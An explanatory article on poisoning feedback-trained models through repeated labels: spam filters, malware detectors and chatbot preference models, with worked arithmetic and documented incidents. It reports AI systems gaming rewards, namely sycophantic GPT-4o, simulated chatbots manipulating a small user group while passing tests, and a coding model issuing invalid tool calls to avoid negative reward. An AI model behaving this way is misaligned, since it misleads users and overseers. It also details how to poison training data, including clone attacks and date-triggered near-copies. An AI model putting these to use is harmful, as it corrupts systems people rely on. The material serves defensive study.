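# Data poisoning of feedback-trained models through repeated labelled inputs

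## How outside feedback becomes training data

Data poisoning means deliberately adding misleading examples to the data a machine-learning system learns from. Systems that keep learning from the public are especially vulnerable. Email providers retrain spam filters on messages that users report, security companies retrain malware detectors on files that outsiders send in, and chatbot developers collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single answers. These are feedback-trained models, which developers retrain on labels, reports, votes or ratings from users or other outsiders. The outsiders supply labelled inputs, each consisting of an item (such as an email, a file or a chatbot answer) and the judgement someone attached to it. Perhaps the simplest way to poison such a model is to submit the same labelled input repeatedly, so that it counts for more than one person's opinion should.

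### Classifiers, training sets and loss

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as spam and not spam. Its developers assemble a training set of labelled inputs rather than writing the sorting rules by hand. An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The loss for an item measures how far the output is from the label, and is close to zero when the two match. Training usually minimizes the total loss over the whole set.

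A repeated example adds to the total error each time it appears. Suppose one email sits in the training set fifty times, labelled "not spam" each time. An error on it adds fifty times as much to the total as an error on an email that appears once, so the algorithm will accept some mistakes on other emails to avoid it. The total is the same whether fifty people sent the label or one person sent it fifty times. Learning methods commonly assume that examples arrive independently, and Huang, Joseph and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011) that an attacker who coordinates submissions breaks that assumption.

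### Training a language model on ratings

A chatbot prompt rarely has one correct answer, so developers train the chatbot on judgements of quality. A preference model, also called a reward model, learns from judgements of which answer is better and then scores new answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

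Two other methods don't use the separate preference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the language model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains it on single answers that someone has marked as good or bad.

The difference matters for outside feedback because a user who taps thumbs up has judged one answer without comparing it with another. For this reason, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) chose KTO in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they simulated a provider that repeatedly deploys a chatbot, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and retrains it. A developer can also keep the reinforcement learning and train a scoring model on the single reactions, as Meta did.

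### Whether user ratings really enter training

Meta reports training its Meta AI chatbot on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart, the "Love" reaction, and used this prediction as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. When this reward had the highest weight tested, live users gave 28% more hearts. The chatbot also began to say goodbye too often, with the share of answers containing "bye" rising about fourfold, from 0.72% to 2.8%. In the training data, messages with "bye" had been about twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, since people tend to send hearts at the end of a conversation. This pattern in the ratings changed the chatbot's behaviour without anyone attacking the system.

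In the best-known case, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

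OpenAI traced the fault to its own training choices and to users' ordinary tendency to favour agreeable answers, so this episode was not an attack. It also called the diagnosis an early assessment and listed changes to memory and fresher data among the possible contributors, so it is unknown how much of the shift came from the ratings. Thumbs data did, however, feed the training of a model with hundreds of millions of users, and the resulting change got past both the offline evaluations and the trial with live users.

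Companies still train on user feedback in 2026, though their public documents mostly state what they may do with it and give few quantities. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (as of August 2026) says that a thumbs up or down may send the entire conversation into training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* also allows the company to train on such feedback. The fastest loop on record is at Cursor, which makes a code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and can ship a new version as often as every five hours.

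Meta uses user feedback more cautiously to train its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, took their main reward from comparisons by trained annotators because they found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering. They also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation, but ended up using them only to select examples for further training. Their DPO stage used a small set of preference data on safety, image generation and general ability. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the algorithm a company uses whether outside ratings feed into it.

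User inputs can also enter the training data without user ratings. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, which relays a 404 Media investigation, describes contractors who grade ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts. In this case the outsider supplies only the prompt, since the contractors supply the labels.

### The path of one label

A chatbot service may well accept only one reaction, such as a thumbs up, per answer. This limit is weak because a user can ask the same question again and rate the new answer too, or do the same from another account.

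The service then logs each rating with its context, so one conversation can become several examples. In Han and colleagues' data, each example held up to ten turns of history, the latest prompt, the answer, and a one or zero for whether the user gave the answer a heart. A user who gives hearts to five answers in a row therefore produces five positive examples that share most of their text. Anthropic keeps rated conversations for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. This protects privacy, but it makes it harder to see during training that one account sent four hundred of the ratings, unless somebody counted ratings per account beforehand.

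Filtering comes next, and practice differs widely. Nie and colleagues first remove material that fails privacy and safety checks. They then convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and remove prompts whose embeddings are too close together. Finally, they limit each character to 3% of the conversations. They designed these steps for balance and coverage, not as a defence, though the pruning should also reduce crude repetition. Han and colleagues applied no major filtering to the heart data. After a light safety filter brought only marginal gains, they kept adversarial examples in and relied on the separate safety reward to offset the harm.

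Filtering the data can also affect what a model learns. Cursor at first discarded examples in which its model had issued an invalid command to a tool. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward for failing.

The developer then aggregates the remaining judgements into training rows. They may keep each rating as its own row, take a majority vote, or merge identical rows and store the count as a label weight, which multiplies the row's contribution to the training loss. Merging this way saves storage but doesn't change the influence of repeated ratings, because one row with a weight of fifty adds as much to the loss as fifty rows with a weight of one.

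Rare labels often gain weight at this stage. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, so Han and colleagues upsampled hearted messages to 10% of a training set of one million. This could increase an attacker's influence. If the sample included every heart, its 100,000 hearted messages would come from a total of roughly 100 million messages. An organised group that gave 1,000 of those hearts would then account for 0.001% of the traffic and 0.1% of the training set.

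Retraining is the last stage at which a label can be counted again. If the developer reuses old data, the same rating enters each new training set. The rating can also have an indirect effect when a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helps pick the answers used to train the next chatbot, as in Nie and colleagues' selection step.

Huang and colleagues show how retraining can magnify a weak attack. Their target was a detector of unusual network traffic that was retrained each week on the previous week's data, excluding whatever it had flagged. An attacker who started with a little junk traffic and increased it by 5% or 15% each week significantly raised the rate of missed attacks within a few weeks. Keeping all past data makes the model harder to shift. For one family of detectors, the number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the model has to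 move. However, the model also adapts ever more slowly to legitimate changes in the data.

### What the attacker controls

A poisoned example is a labelled input that someone submits to make the trained model behave as they want. In the threat model that fits most public feedback, the attacker chooses the input, the label and the number of submissions, but not the rest of the training set or the training method. Huang and colleagues call this an insertion model, in which a spammer can write any message but inject only a limited number. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison share is that number as a fraction of the training set. Although the attacker does not choose the training algorithm, Huang and colleagues advise designers to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows it.

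How much control an attacker has over the label depends on the service. Huang and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a spam filter for individuals and small organisations, and thought it implausible that its users would mislabel their own mail to corrupt it. An attacker therefore had to send messages that the victim would honestly mark as spam. They thought deliberate mislabelling was plausible for webmail, where many account holders may be malicious. With a chatbot, the attacker chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the answer being rated, so the attacker must get it to produce an answer worth rewarding.

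Attacks also differ in how broad their target is. Some target one input or topic, as in Huang and colleagues' example of a business owner who wants a competitor's filter to block emailed orders from customers. Other attacks try to make the filter so inaccurate overall that the victim switches it off. Campaigns can fall anywhere between the two, including the floods of false "not spam" reports against Gmail and the rating of chatbot answers to plant one behaviour.

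Repetition suits narrow attacks because every copy adds weight to the same example. Narrow damage is also harder to notice. Any decent test set will reveal a fall in overall accuracy, but a mail filter that has learned to pass one sender's messages can keep its average score. Williams and colleagues found a similar effect without an attacker. When only 2% of their simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the chatbot learned to give it to those users and behaved properly with the rest. The manipulative models in their experiments often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. The simulated users were themselves language models, so the 2% figure is weak evidence about real populations, but the result suggests that average scores can hide harm to a small group.

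### Forms of repetition

An account is one registered identity, and a contributor is the person or group behind it, who may hold many accounts. An attacker can repeat a label in three ways, which differ in the accounts used and the wording of the input.

An attacker with one account can submit two hundred exact copies of an email, each marked "not spam." Both the text and the account name then repeat in the log. The attacker can instead send near-copies, which differ slightly in wording or form but teach the model the same thing, such as two hundred versions of the email with the greeting changed and the sentences shuffled. A search for identical texts then finds nothing, although the account name still repeats. The attacker can also submit the same email and label once from each of two hundred accounts, so that no single account looks busy. An attacker who combines these methods, sending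 two hundred reworded emails from two hundred accounts, leaves neither identical texts nor an overactive account in the log.

Honest feedback also repeats, and every defence has to account for this. When a spammer sends one message to fifty million addresses and a million recipients report it, the log fills within hours with copies of a single labelled input from a million accounts. A flood of reports from a million bought accounts could look much the same. The honest reports are about the best evidence a spam filter can get, mostly because there are so many of them, whereas a single report may be an accident. Merging the million reports into one discards the evidence their number provides, but counting them all lets anyone with enough accounts fake that evidence.

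Chatbots face a milder form of the same problem. Thousands of people ask the same question in nearly the same words and reward the same kinds of reply. Nie and colleagues' cap on characters would limit both a character whose popularity a coordinated group had inflated and one that many people simply like to talk to.

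## What copies do to a classifier

How far a repeated label moves a classifier depends on the number of copies, how badly the model fits them initially, and how much other data involves the same features. For simple classifiers, a few lines of arithmetic give the effect exactly.

### Copies as weights

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on one labelled input z. Training on n labelled inputs usually means looking for the θ with the lowest average loss:

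L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(z₁, θ) + ℓ(z₂, θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ, θ)]

If someone adds k copies of a labelled input z, the bracket gains k identical terms, which add up to k × ℓ(z, θ). A single row with a label weight of k adds the same amount. The two training sets therefore have the same loss at every θ, so the same θ minimises both. The factor in front changes from 1/n to 1/(n + k), but multiplying a function by a different positive constant doesn't change which θ minimises it.

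Fifty copies of a row add exactly as much to the loss as one row with a weight of fifty, but some training procedures follow this equality only roughly. Large models are trained on small random batches, so fifty scattered copies produce fifty small updates, while the weighted row produces a single large update that can overshoot. Other methods don't sum losses. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new item by a vote among the most similar training items. If five items vote, three copies of one item are enough to decide the label at that point.

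### How far a few copies move the model

Suppose training has settled at θ̂, the lowest point of L. Adding k copies of z adds (k/n) × ℓ(z, θ) to the function, and the lowest point shifts. For a small number of copies, the parameters move by about

Δθ ≈ −(k/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

Statisticians call this kind of estimate an influence function. The last term, ∇ℓ(z, θ̂), is the gradient of the loss on the copied example, z. It has one number per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss on z rises as that parameter increases. The numbers are large when the model gets z badly wrong and close to zero when it already fits z. The minus sign means that the parameters move in a direction that reduces the loss on z.

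H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss on the existing data curves upward around θ̂. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the shift in directions where the existing data constrain the parameters tightly and enlarges it in directions where the constraint is weak. The factor k/n is the number of copies divided by the size of the original training set.

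At θ̂ the slope of L is zero. After a small move Δθ, the slope of L is about H × Δθ, and the copies add a slope of about (k/n) × ∇ℓ(z, θ̂). These two slopes must sum to zero at the new minimum, and solving for Δθ gives the formula.

While the number of copies an attacker adds is small, doubling it doubles the shift in the classifier. Each copy has the most effect where there is little honest data. For example, a copied email shifts the weight of a small company's name, which may appear in perhaps ten honest emails, more than the weight of a word like "meeting," which appears in thousands.

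The formula is much less accurate for large neural networks, because their loss has many low points and long flat stretches, and training often stops before reaching a low point.

### Why later copies count for less

A logistic model gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present in an input, and converts the sum into p, the predicted probability that the input is spam. The sum is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a sum of zero means p is 0.5.

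In this model, the gradient from a copy labelled "not spam" pushes the log-odds of spam down with a force of p, the predicted probability of spam, and a copy labelled "spam" pushes them up with a force of 1 − p. If the model rates an email at 90% spam, a false "not spam" label pushes with a force of 0.9. Once the rating has fallen to 10%, the same label pushes with a force of only 0.1, because the model now fits it, while each honest "spam" label pushes back with a force of 0.9, up from 0.1.

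If honest users have labelled an email 100 times, 90 times as "spam" and 10 times as "not spam," and no other email shares its features, the best-fitting probability of spam is 90%, and the log-odds are ln 9 = 2.20. If an attacker then adds k false "not spam" copies, the new best-fitting probability p satisfies 90 × (1 − p) = (10 + k) × p, so p = 90/(100 + k).

| False "not spam" copies | Probability of spam | Log-odds |
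|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.50 |
| 80 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 170 | 33% | −0.69 |
| 800 | 10% | −2.20 |

Eighty copies lower the model's probability of spam to 50%, and 170 lower it to one third. Lowering it further to 10% takes another 630 copies. The first copy lowers the probability by 0.9 percentage points, the eighty-first by 0.3 and the 171st by 0.1.

With the same numbers, the influence formula is close for one copy but useless for eighty. With n = 100, a gradient of 0.9 and a curvature of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, it predicts that each copy lowers the log-odds by 0.1. The first copy actually lowers them by 0.095. For ten copies the formula predicts a fall of 1.00, but the actual fall is 0.69. For eighty it predicts 8.0, but the actual fall is 2.20.

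Diminishing returns protect a defender only modestly, because an attacker rarely needs to reverse the verdict completely. A filter that blocks mail rated above 80% would let this email through after 13 copies. The poisoned share can also look harmless, since 80 copies are 44% of the labels on this input but only 0.008% of a training set of a million examples.

The example is simplified, since real emails share words, senders and layouts. Other spam with the same features counteracts the false labels, but if the copies outweigh it, that spam is also more likely to get through. For some linear classifiers, an attacker can achieve the strongest attack with just two distinct points, copied often enough.

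### A filter that counts words

SpamBayes, the filter that Huang and colleagues discussed, doesn't minimise a loss. It counts the emails in which each word appears, and copies raise those counts directly. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues set out its scoring rule in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). The filter splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives each token w a raw spam score:

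P(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / [N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w)]

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and good emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. The score compares the share of spam that contains w with the share of good mail that contains it. A word equally common in both gets a score of 0.5.

A word that has appeared only once or twice would get an extreme score on hardly any evidence, so SpamBayes smooths the result:

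f(w) = [s / (s + N(w))] × x + [N(w) / (s + N(w))] × P(w)

N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word. The constant x is the score the filter gives a word that appears in none of them, and s sets how much evidence it takes to outweigh that default score.

SpamBayes gives a new email a score between 0 and 1 by combining the scores of up to 150 tokens. It uses the tokens with the most extreme scores and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. By default, it labels an email as good if its score is at most 0.15, as spam if the score is above 0.9, and as "unsure" otherwise.

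In a training set of 1,000 good emails and 1,000 spam emails, a word that appears in 10 of the good ones and none of the spam has a raw score of 0. Nelson and colleagues give no values for x and s, but with illustrative values of x = 0.5 and s = 1, the smoothed score is 0.05, so the word is strong evidence of good mail.

The filter then trains on 100 attack emails that contain the word, all labelled as spam. N_S rises to 1,100 and N_S(w) to 100. The raw score becomes 100,000 / (100,000 + 11,000) = 0.90, so the filter now treats the word as strong evidence of spam.

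| Attack emails with the word | Raw score | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The curve flattens much as it did for the logistic model. Ten emails are enough to make the word neutral, at which point SpamBayes ignores it. The next ninety make it evidence of spam, so it counts against the legitimate mail it used to help through the filter. Going from 100 to 200 emails has almost no further effect.

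The scores of common words are much harder to change. If a word appears in 500 of the 1,000 good emails and 300 of the 1,000 spam emails, the same 100 attack emails raise its raw score only from 0.38 to 0.42. Repeating a word fifty times in one email doesn't help, because the filter counts emails rather than occurrences. The attacker has to send more emails, and near-copies work as well as exact ones if they keep the target words.

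Each attack email also slightly lowers the scores of spam words it leaves out, because it adds to the total number of spam emails without adding to those words' counts. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, tried to exploit this dilution in a similar word-counting filter. He added spam whose body was a single random eight-letter word, nearly always a new one, and let the filter retrain on its own verdicts. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam emails delivered. He concluded that poisoning such filters was real "but either impractical or defeatable."

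### The experiments of 2008

Two years later Nelson and colleagues showed that attack emails making up 1% of the training set could make SpamBayes useless. They assumed that an organisation filters many users' mail with one copy of SpamBayes and retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly. The attacker could choose the body of each attack email but not its headers, and the filter always trained on these emails as spam.

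The attacker therefore could not choose the label, which explains why the attacks made the filter lose good mail instead of letting spam in. Nelson and colleagues thought attack emails labelled as good mail could do more harm and put spam in the inbox.

Under SpamBayes' rule, adding a word to an attack email never lowers the score of the message the attacker wants blocked. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim therefore does best to include every word that might occur in good mail, which is called a dictionary attack. Nelson and colleagues tried it with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old system of internet discussion groups. Every email in an attack had an empty header and contained the whole list, so the emails were copies for a filter that only counts words.

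Nelson and colleagues drew their training sets from a public collection of 92,189 emails based on the mail of the energy company Enron. With 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, 101 attack emails made up 1% of the set. At that share, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of good mail. The ordinary dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings of real messages. The researchers judged that even this weaker list, at the same share, would leave most users with no benefit from the filter.

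The Usenet attack would have been conspicuous because its 204 emails, only 2% of the messages, contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. A limit on message length might have stopped it, though an attacker could respond with a shorter list of well-chosen words.

In the focused attack, the attacker wants to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and fills the attack emails with words that message is likely to contain. These emails don't need to be giant. Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 20 legitimate emails, using a training set of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. Their simulated attacker guessed each word of the target email correctly with a fixed probability.

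When the attacker guessed half the target email's words, 100 attack emails caused the filter to misclassify it 32% of the time. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of the words changed the verdict on 60% of the targets. The paper gives those 300 emails as 16% of the original training set, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%, so one of the figures must be wrong. The sample of 20 targets is also small, with each one accounting for five percentage points.

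After a dictionary attack, Nelson and colleagues tried resetting the filter's cut-offs from the training data, on the theory that the attack raised all scores together and left their order intact. The filter stopped marking good mail as spam, but it labelled nearly all spam "unsure," even when attack emails made up 1% of the training set. Their other defence, which tests each email's effect on accuracy before training on it, caught the dictionary emails but missed those from focused attacks.

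### Tests on other filters

In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz used the focused attack against online elections. Helios, an internet voting system, emails voters their login details, so a voter whose filter hides that email may never vote. The researchers wrote 50 crude attack emails that alternated words from Helios's standard messages with typical spam words. They trained Bogofilter, another word-counting filter, on the attack emails one at a time and checked how it rated 12 genuine election messages.

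In one run, Bogofilter was first trained on 11,000 ordinary messages, and only a few attack emails were enough to change its ratings sharply. More training mail made the filter harder to shift. Even with the full collection of mail, though, fewer than 50 attack emails in some cases pushed a genuine message above the 99% spam threshold. These results are for the worst case, in which the victim marks every attack email as spam. Bogofilter can also be set to train on its own classifications, and then the attack needs no action from the victim.

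The researchers never ran the test on Gmail. Its users share a filter, and the researchers feared their experiment might cause it to hide real election mail from other people.

In a test on a larger, more modern filter, the share of poisoned data was less alarming, but the poisoning was harder to detect. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how the security company Kaspersky attacked DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds suspicious emails for a second scan. The simulated attack aimed to make the network quarantine all mail from one company.

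DeepQuarantine reads only the technical headers of an email, but its training labels come from the wider anti-spam system, which also checks the body. An attacker can therefore get emails labelled as spam without submitting any labels. The attacker sends emails that imitate a company's headers and carry an obvious advertisement or a known phishing link in the body. The wider system labels them as spam because of the body, and DeepQuarantine learns to associate the company's headers with spam.

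These poisoned examples were near-copies that shared the company's domain and header layout, each with a random message ID. Once they made up more than about 5% of the training set, the model strongly tended to quarantine the company's real mail, but its precision (the share of its spam verdicts that were right) and recall (the share of spam it caught) barely changed. The testers had put the same share of poisoned examples in the test data, which probably helped hide the damage, because a model that had learned the false labels would score well on them. The same thing could happen in practice, because DeepQuarantine's test data came from the same stream of mail as its training data.

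Securelist notes that poisoning 5% of more than 100 million training emails would mean sending over 5 million, which monitoring would probably pick up. For an attack meant to work on the model's release date, adding a timestamp for that date to the message IDs cut the necessary share to 0.1%, which is still about 100,000 emails. When the testers used a date one year later, their checks found no trace of the attack.

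The experiments on SpamBayes and DeepQuarantine used different features, attacks and measures of success, so their figures of 1% and 5% don't show that neural networks are five times harder to poison. In both, the damage to a chosen sender depended on the data relevant to that sender, and the overall share of poisoned data is a poor guide to that.

### Attacks on deployed systems

Attackers of Gmail's spam classifier could choose an email's label by reporting it as "not spam." Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly did this with huge numbers of spam emails. He counted at least four large attempts to shift the classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

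Bursztein was in a position to see the reports, so this is good evidence that spammers thought the method worth their effort. It doesn't show that the method worked. Bursztein doesn't say how many reports or accounts were involved, or whether any attempt changed what Gmail let through. Gmail also combined several systems, including a sender-reputation system, a large linear classifier and a deep-learning classifier, so an attempt could have changed one without changing the final decision.

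The 90/10 example suggests that false reports would be most effective early in a spam campaign, before many recipients have reacted. If a campaign has already drawn a million honest labels in that proportion, the attacker needs 800,000 false ones to reach even chances. If it has drawn only a hundred, the attacker needs 80.

Antivirus companies have a different weakness because they learn from one another. Many send suspicious files to VirusTotal, a Google service that collects and shares files and verdicts across the industry. In a 2010 presentation, Kaspersky described creating ten harmless files and telling VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had declared all ten dangerous. Their verdicts appeared independent but stemmed from one company's false labels, and nobody had submitted copies of the files.

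In August 2015, Reuters reported allegations from two anonymous former Kaspersky employees, in an article also carried by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. They said the company had spent more than ten years secretly tricking rivals' products into flagging harmless files, most heavily between 2009 and 2013. According to them, Kaspersky engineers inserted bad code into common, important programs and sent the altered files anonymously to VirusTotal. A rival's product would flag the altered file, then also flag the clean original because it looked so similar. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast.

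Kaspersky Lab denied all the allegations, and its co-founder Eugene Kaspersky called them false in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015). Kaspersky Lab (2015) said that it had been a victim in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, and that leading antivirus companies had met in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks. After Reuters published a second story, about alleged internal emails, Kaspersky Lab (2015) repeated the denial and questioned whether the emails were genuine.

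Antivirus companies did receive doctored files, whoever sent them. Microsoft's head of anti-malware research told Reuters that in March 2013 the company's antivirus program had quarantined legitimate printer code because it resembled an altered version. His team later found hundreds, and eventually thousands, of good files that someone had changed to look bad. Avast found altered network drivers duplicated for different language versions. AVG's former technology chief described waves of bad samples, usually four a year for about four years, which stopped after the company installed special filters and improved its detection engine.

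None of this identifies the culprit. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case, and an Avast executive had suspected malware writers. Boris Sharov, chief executive of the rival Russian firm Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that he doubted the accusation. His company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory, where seven products flagged them as malicious. A week later, half the antivirus products flagged them, although Dr.Web had never labelled the files as bad. His test supports the weaker claim that many vendors copied verdicts without checking them.

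The reports about 2013 don't show that the doctored files entered a machine-learning model's training data, either. The products may just have matched new files against ones they had already flagged as malicious. A case from 2020 is closer to training-data poisoning. It appears in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks files and demands payment. Many samples had reached a file-sharing platform, which the catalogue identifies as VirusTotal, within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings, the same compile time, and code that was 74% to 98% similar. Someone had produced many variants by running one real sample through metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code.

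Most of the uploaded near-copies wouldn't run, but several antivirus vendors still classified them as the ransomware. The vendors, not the uploader, attached that label. A detector trained on these files might give too much weight to code that does nothing. MITRE states that the samples poisoned the data used to recognise this ransomware family, but it gives no sample count, names no affected product and reports no measured change in detection. The uploader and motive are unknown. This is the most recent of these incidents, and none of them shows how a classifier in use in 2026 would respond.

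## What repeated comparisons do to a preference model

A preference model's scores come from raters' choices between pairs of answers. An attacker can vote repeatedly on the same pair, which works much like repeating a false spam label. An attacker can also add near-copies of an answer to the set that raters compare, and this can change which answer ranks first even when every vote is honest.

### From votes to scores

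Most preference models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns scores into chances of winning a comparison. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as the canonical starting point, and DPO uses the same formula. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater picks A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A's chance of being preferred depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. That chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1, and 88% when A leads by 2.

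Suppose a raters vote for A and b raters vote for B. Let d stand for the difference r(A) − r(B), and p for the chance of an A vote that the formula gives at that difference. The training loss for this pair is

a × ln(1 + e^−d) + b × ln(1 + e^d)

Each vote for A adds a term that shrinks as d rises, and each vote for B adds a term that grows. The slope of the sum is b × p − a × (1 − p). At the lowest point the slope is zero, so p = a/(a + b), and the model predicts exactly the share of votes that A received. Solving for the difference gives

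d = ln(a/b)

The fitted difference is therefore the logarithm of the vote ratio, the same log-odds that appeared in the spam example.

The formula breaks down when the vote is unanimous. With b = 0 the loss keeps falling as d grows, so no finite difference minimises it and training would keep pushing the scores apart. Regularisation prevents this by adding a penalty for large scores, commonly λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, where λ sets the penalty's strength. With λ = 1 and two answers, ten unanimous votes give a difference of 2.13, a hundred give 3.91 and a thousand give 5.83. The examples below omit the penalty unless they mention it, because it hardly affects pairs with many votes on both sides.

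### Extra votes on one pair

If 70 raters prefer A and 30 prefer B, the fitted difference between their scores is ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85. An attacker who wants B to win can vote for it repeatedly.

| Extra votes for B | Total votes, A to B | Fitted difference | Predicted chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 to 30 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 10 | 70 to 40 | 0.56 | 64% |
| 40 | 70 to 70 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 100 | 70 to 130 | −0.62 | 35% |
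| 400 | 70 to 430 | −1.82 | 14% |

Forty extra votes for B erase A's lead, and a hundred give B a lead of 0.62. Later votes have less effect, as in the spam example, but the attacker may only need B to rank above A.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent systems do this and treat the minority votes as noise. Majority voting makes the attack all-or-nothing instead of gradual. In the 70 to 30 example, 39 extra votes for B would have no effect, but 41 would reverse the label.

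### Average win rate

When there are more than two answers, an answer's score depends on all its opponents. Its average win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against an opponent drawn at random from the set. By convention, an answer beats itself half the time, so the average can include every answer in the set.

A Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers exactly by this number in the ideal case where every pair gets the same number of votes and the model can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues' proof uses the same step as the two-answer case. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each answer's score is zero, so the wins the model predicts for that answer, summed over its opponents, equal its actual wins. If one answer has a higher score than another, the model predicts more wins for it against every opponent, so an answer with more actual wins must have the higher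 score.

The penalty doesn't change this ranking. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, derive the corresponding condition for the regularised fit: an answer's actual wins equal its predicted wins plus a term proportional to its score. This sum still rises with the score.

Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower. The rule favours broadly acceptable candidates over divisive ones, but a known weakness is that the result depends on who else is standing.

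### One extra answer, no change of opinion

Suppose raters compare three answers. A beats B in 60% of comparisons, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 75%. A wins both its contests and comes first. Then somebody adds a clone of C, an answer so similar that raters treat it just as they treat C.

| Answer | Average win rate before | Average win rate with the clone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 56.7% | 57.5% |
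| B | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| C | 38.3% | 41.3% |

B now ranks first, although no rater has changed their mind and 60% still prefer A to B. B wins an especially large share of its comparisons with C, and the clone of C adds more of these wins. A's fitted score was 0.07 higher than B's and is now 0.11 lower.

The next stage of training can enlarge these small gaps. Under the usual RLHF objective, the relative odds of two answers change by a factor of e^(β × gap), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. With β = 10, training would double A's odds relative to B before the clone is added, but nearly triple B's odds relative to A afterwards.

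To promote answer B over answer A, the attacker has to clone an answer that B beats more often than A does, because a clone helps whichever rival beats that answer more often. Cloning B would widen A's lead, since A beats B and would also beat the copy. A reviewer looking for suspicious copies of B would therefore find none.

Removing the extra text doesn't necessarily undo the damage. If a developer merges the clone into C but keeps both sets of votes, C has twice as many comparisons, and A and B end up with the same scores they had with the clone present. The developer also has to average the votes within each pair, so that a pair with 200 votes counts no more than a pair with 100.

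Extra votes can work in the same way. If each of the three original pairs has 100 votes, six false votes for B over A are enough to put B ahead of A. Seventeen false votes for B over C also put B ahead of A, even though none of them compares A with B. The model has to raise B's score to account for its wins over C, and A's 60 to 40 lead over B is too small to keep A ahead. Counting votes separately for each pair would show nothing odd between A and B.

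### A definition and a repair

Procaccia and colleagues set out to define what a preference model should do when such duplicates appear. Their requirement, robustness to approximate clones, compares the scores learned before and after someone adds one answer. For any existing set of answers and any tolerance δ, however small, there must be a distance ε that makes two things true whenever the new answer lies within ε of an old one:

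- The new answer and the old one it resembles get scores that differ by at most δ.
- No existing answer's score changes by more than δ.

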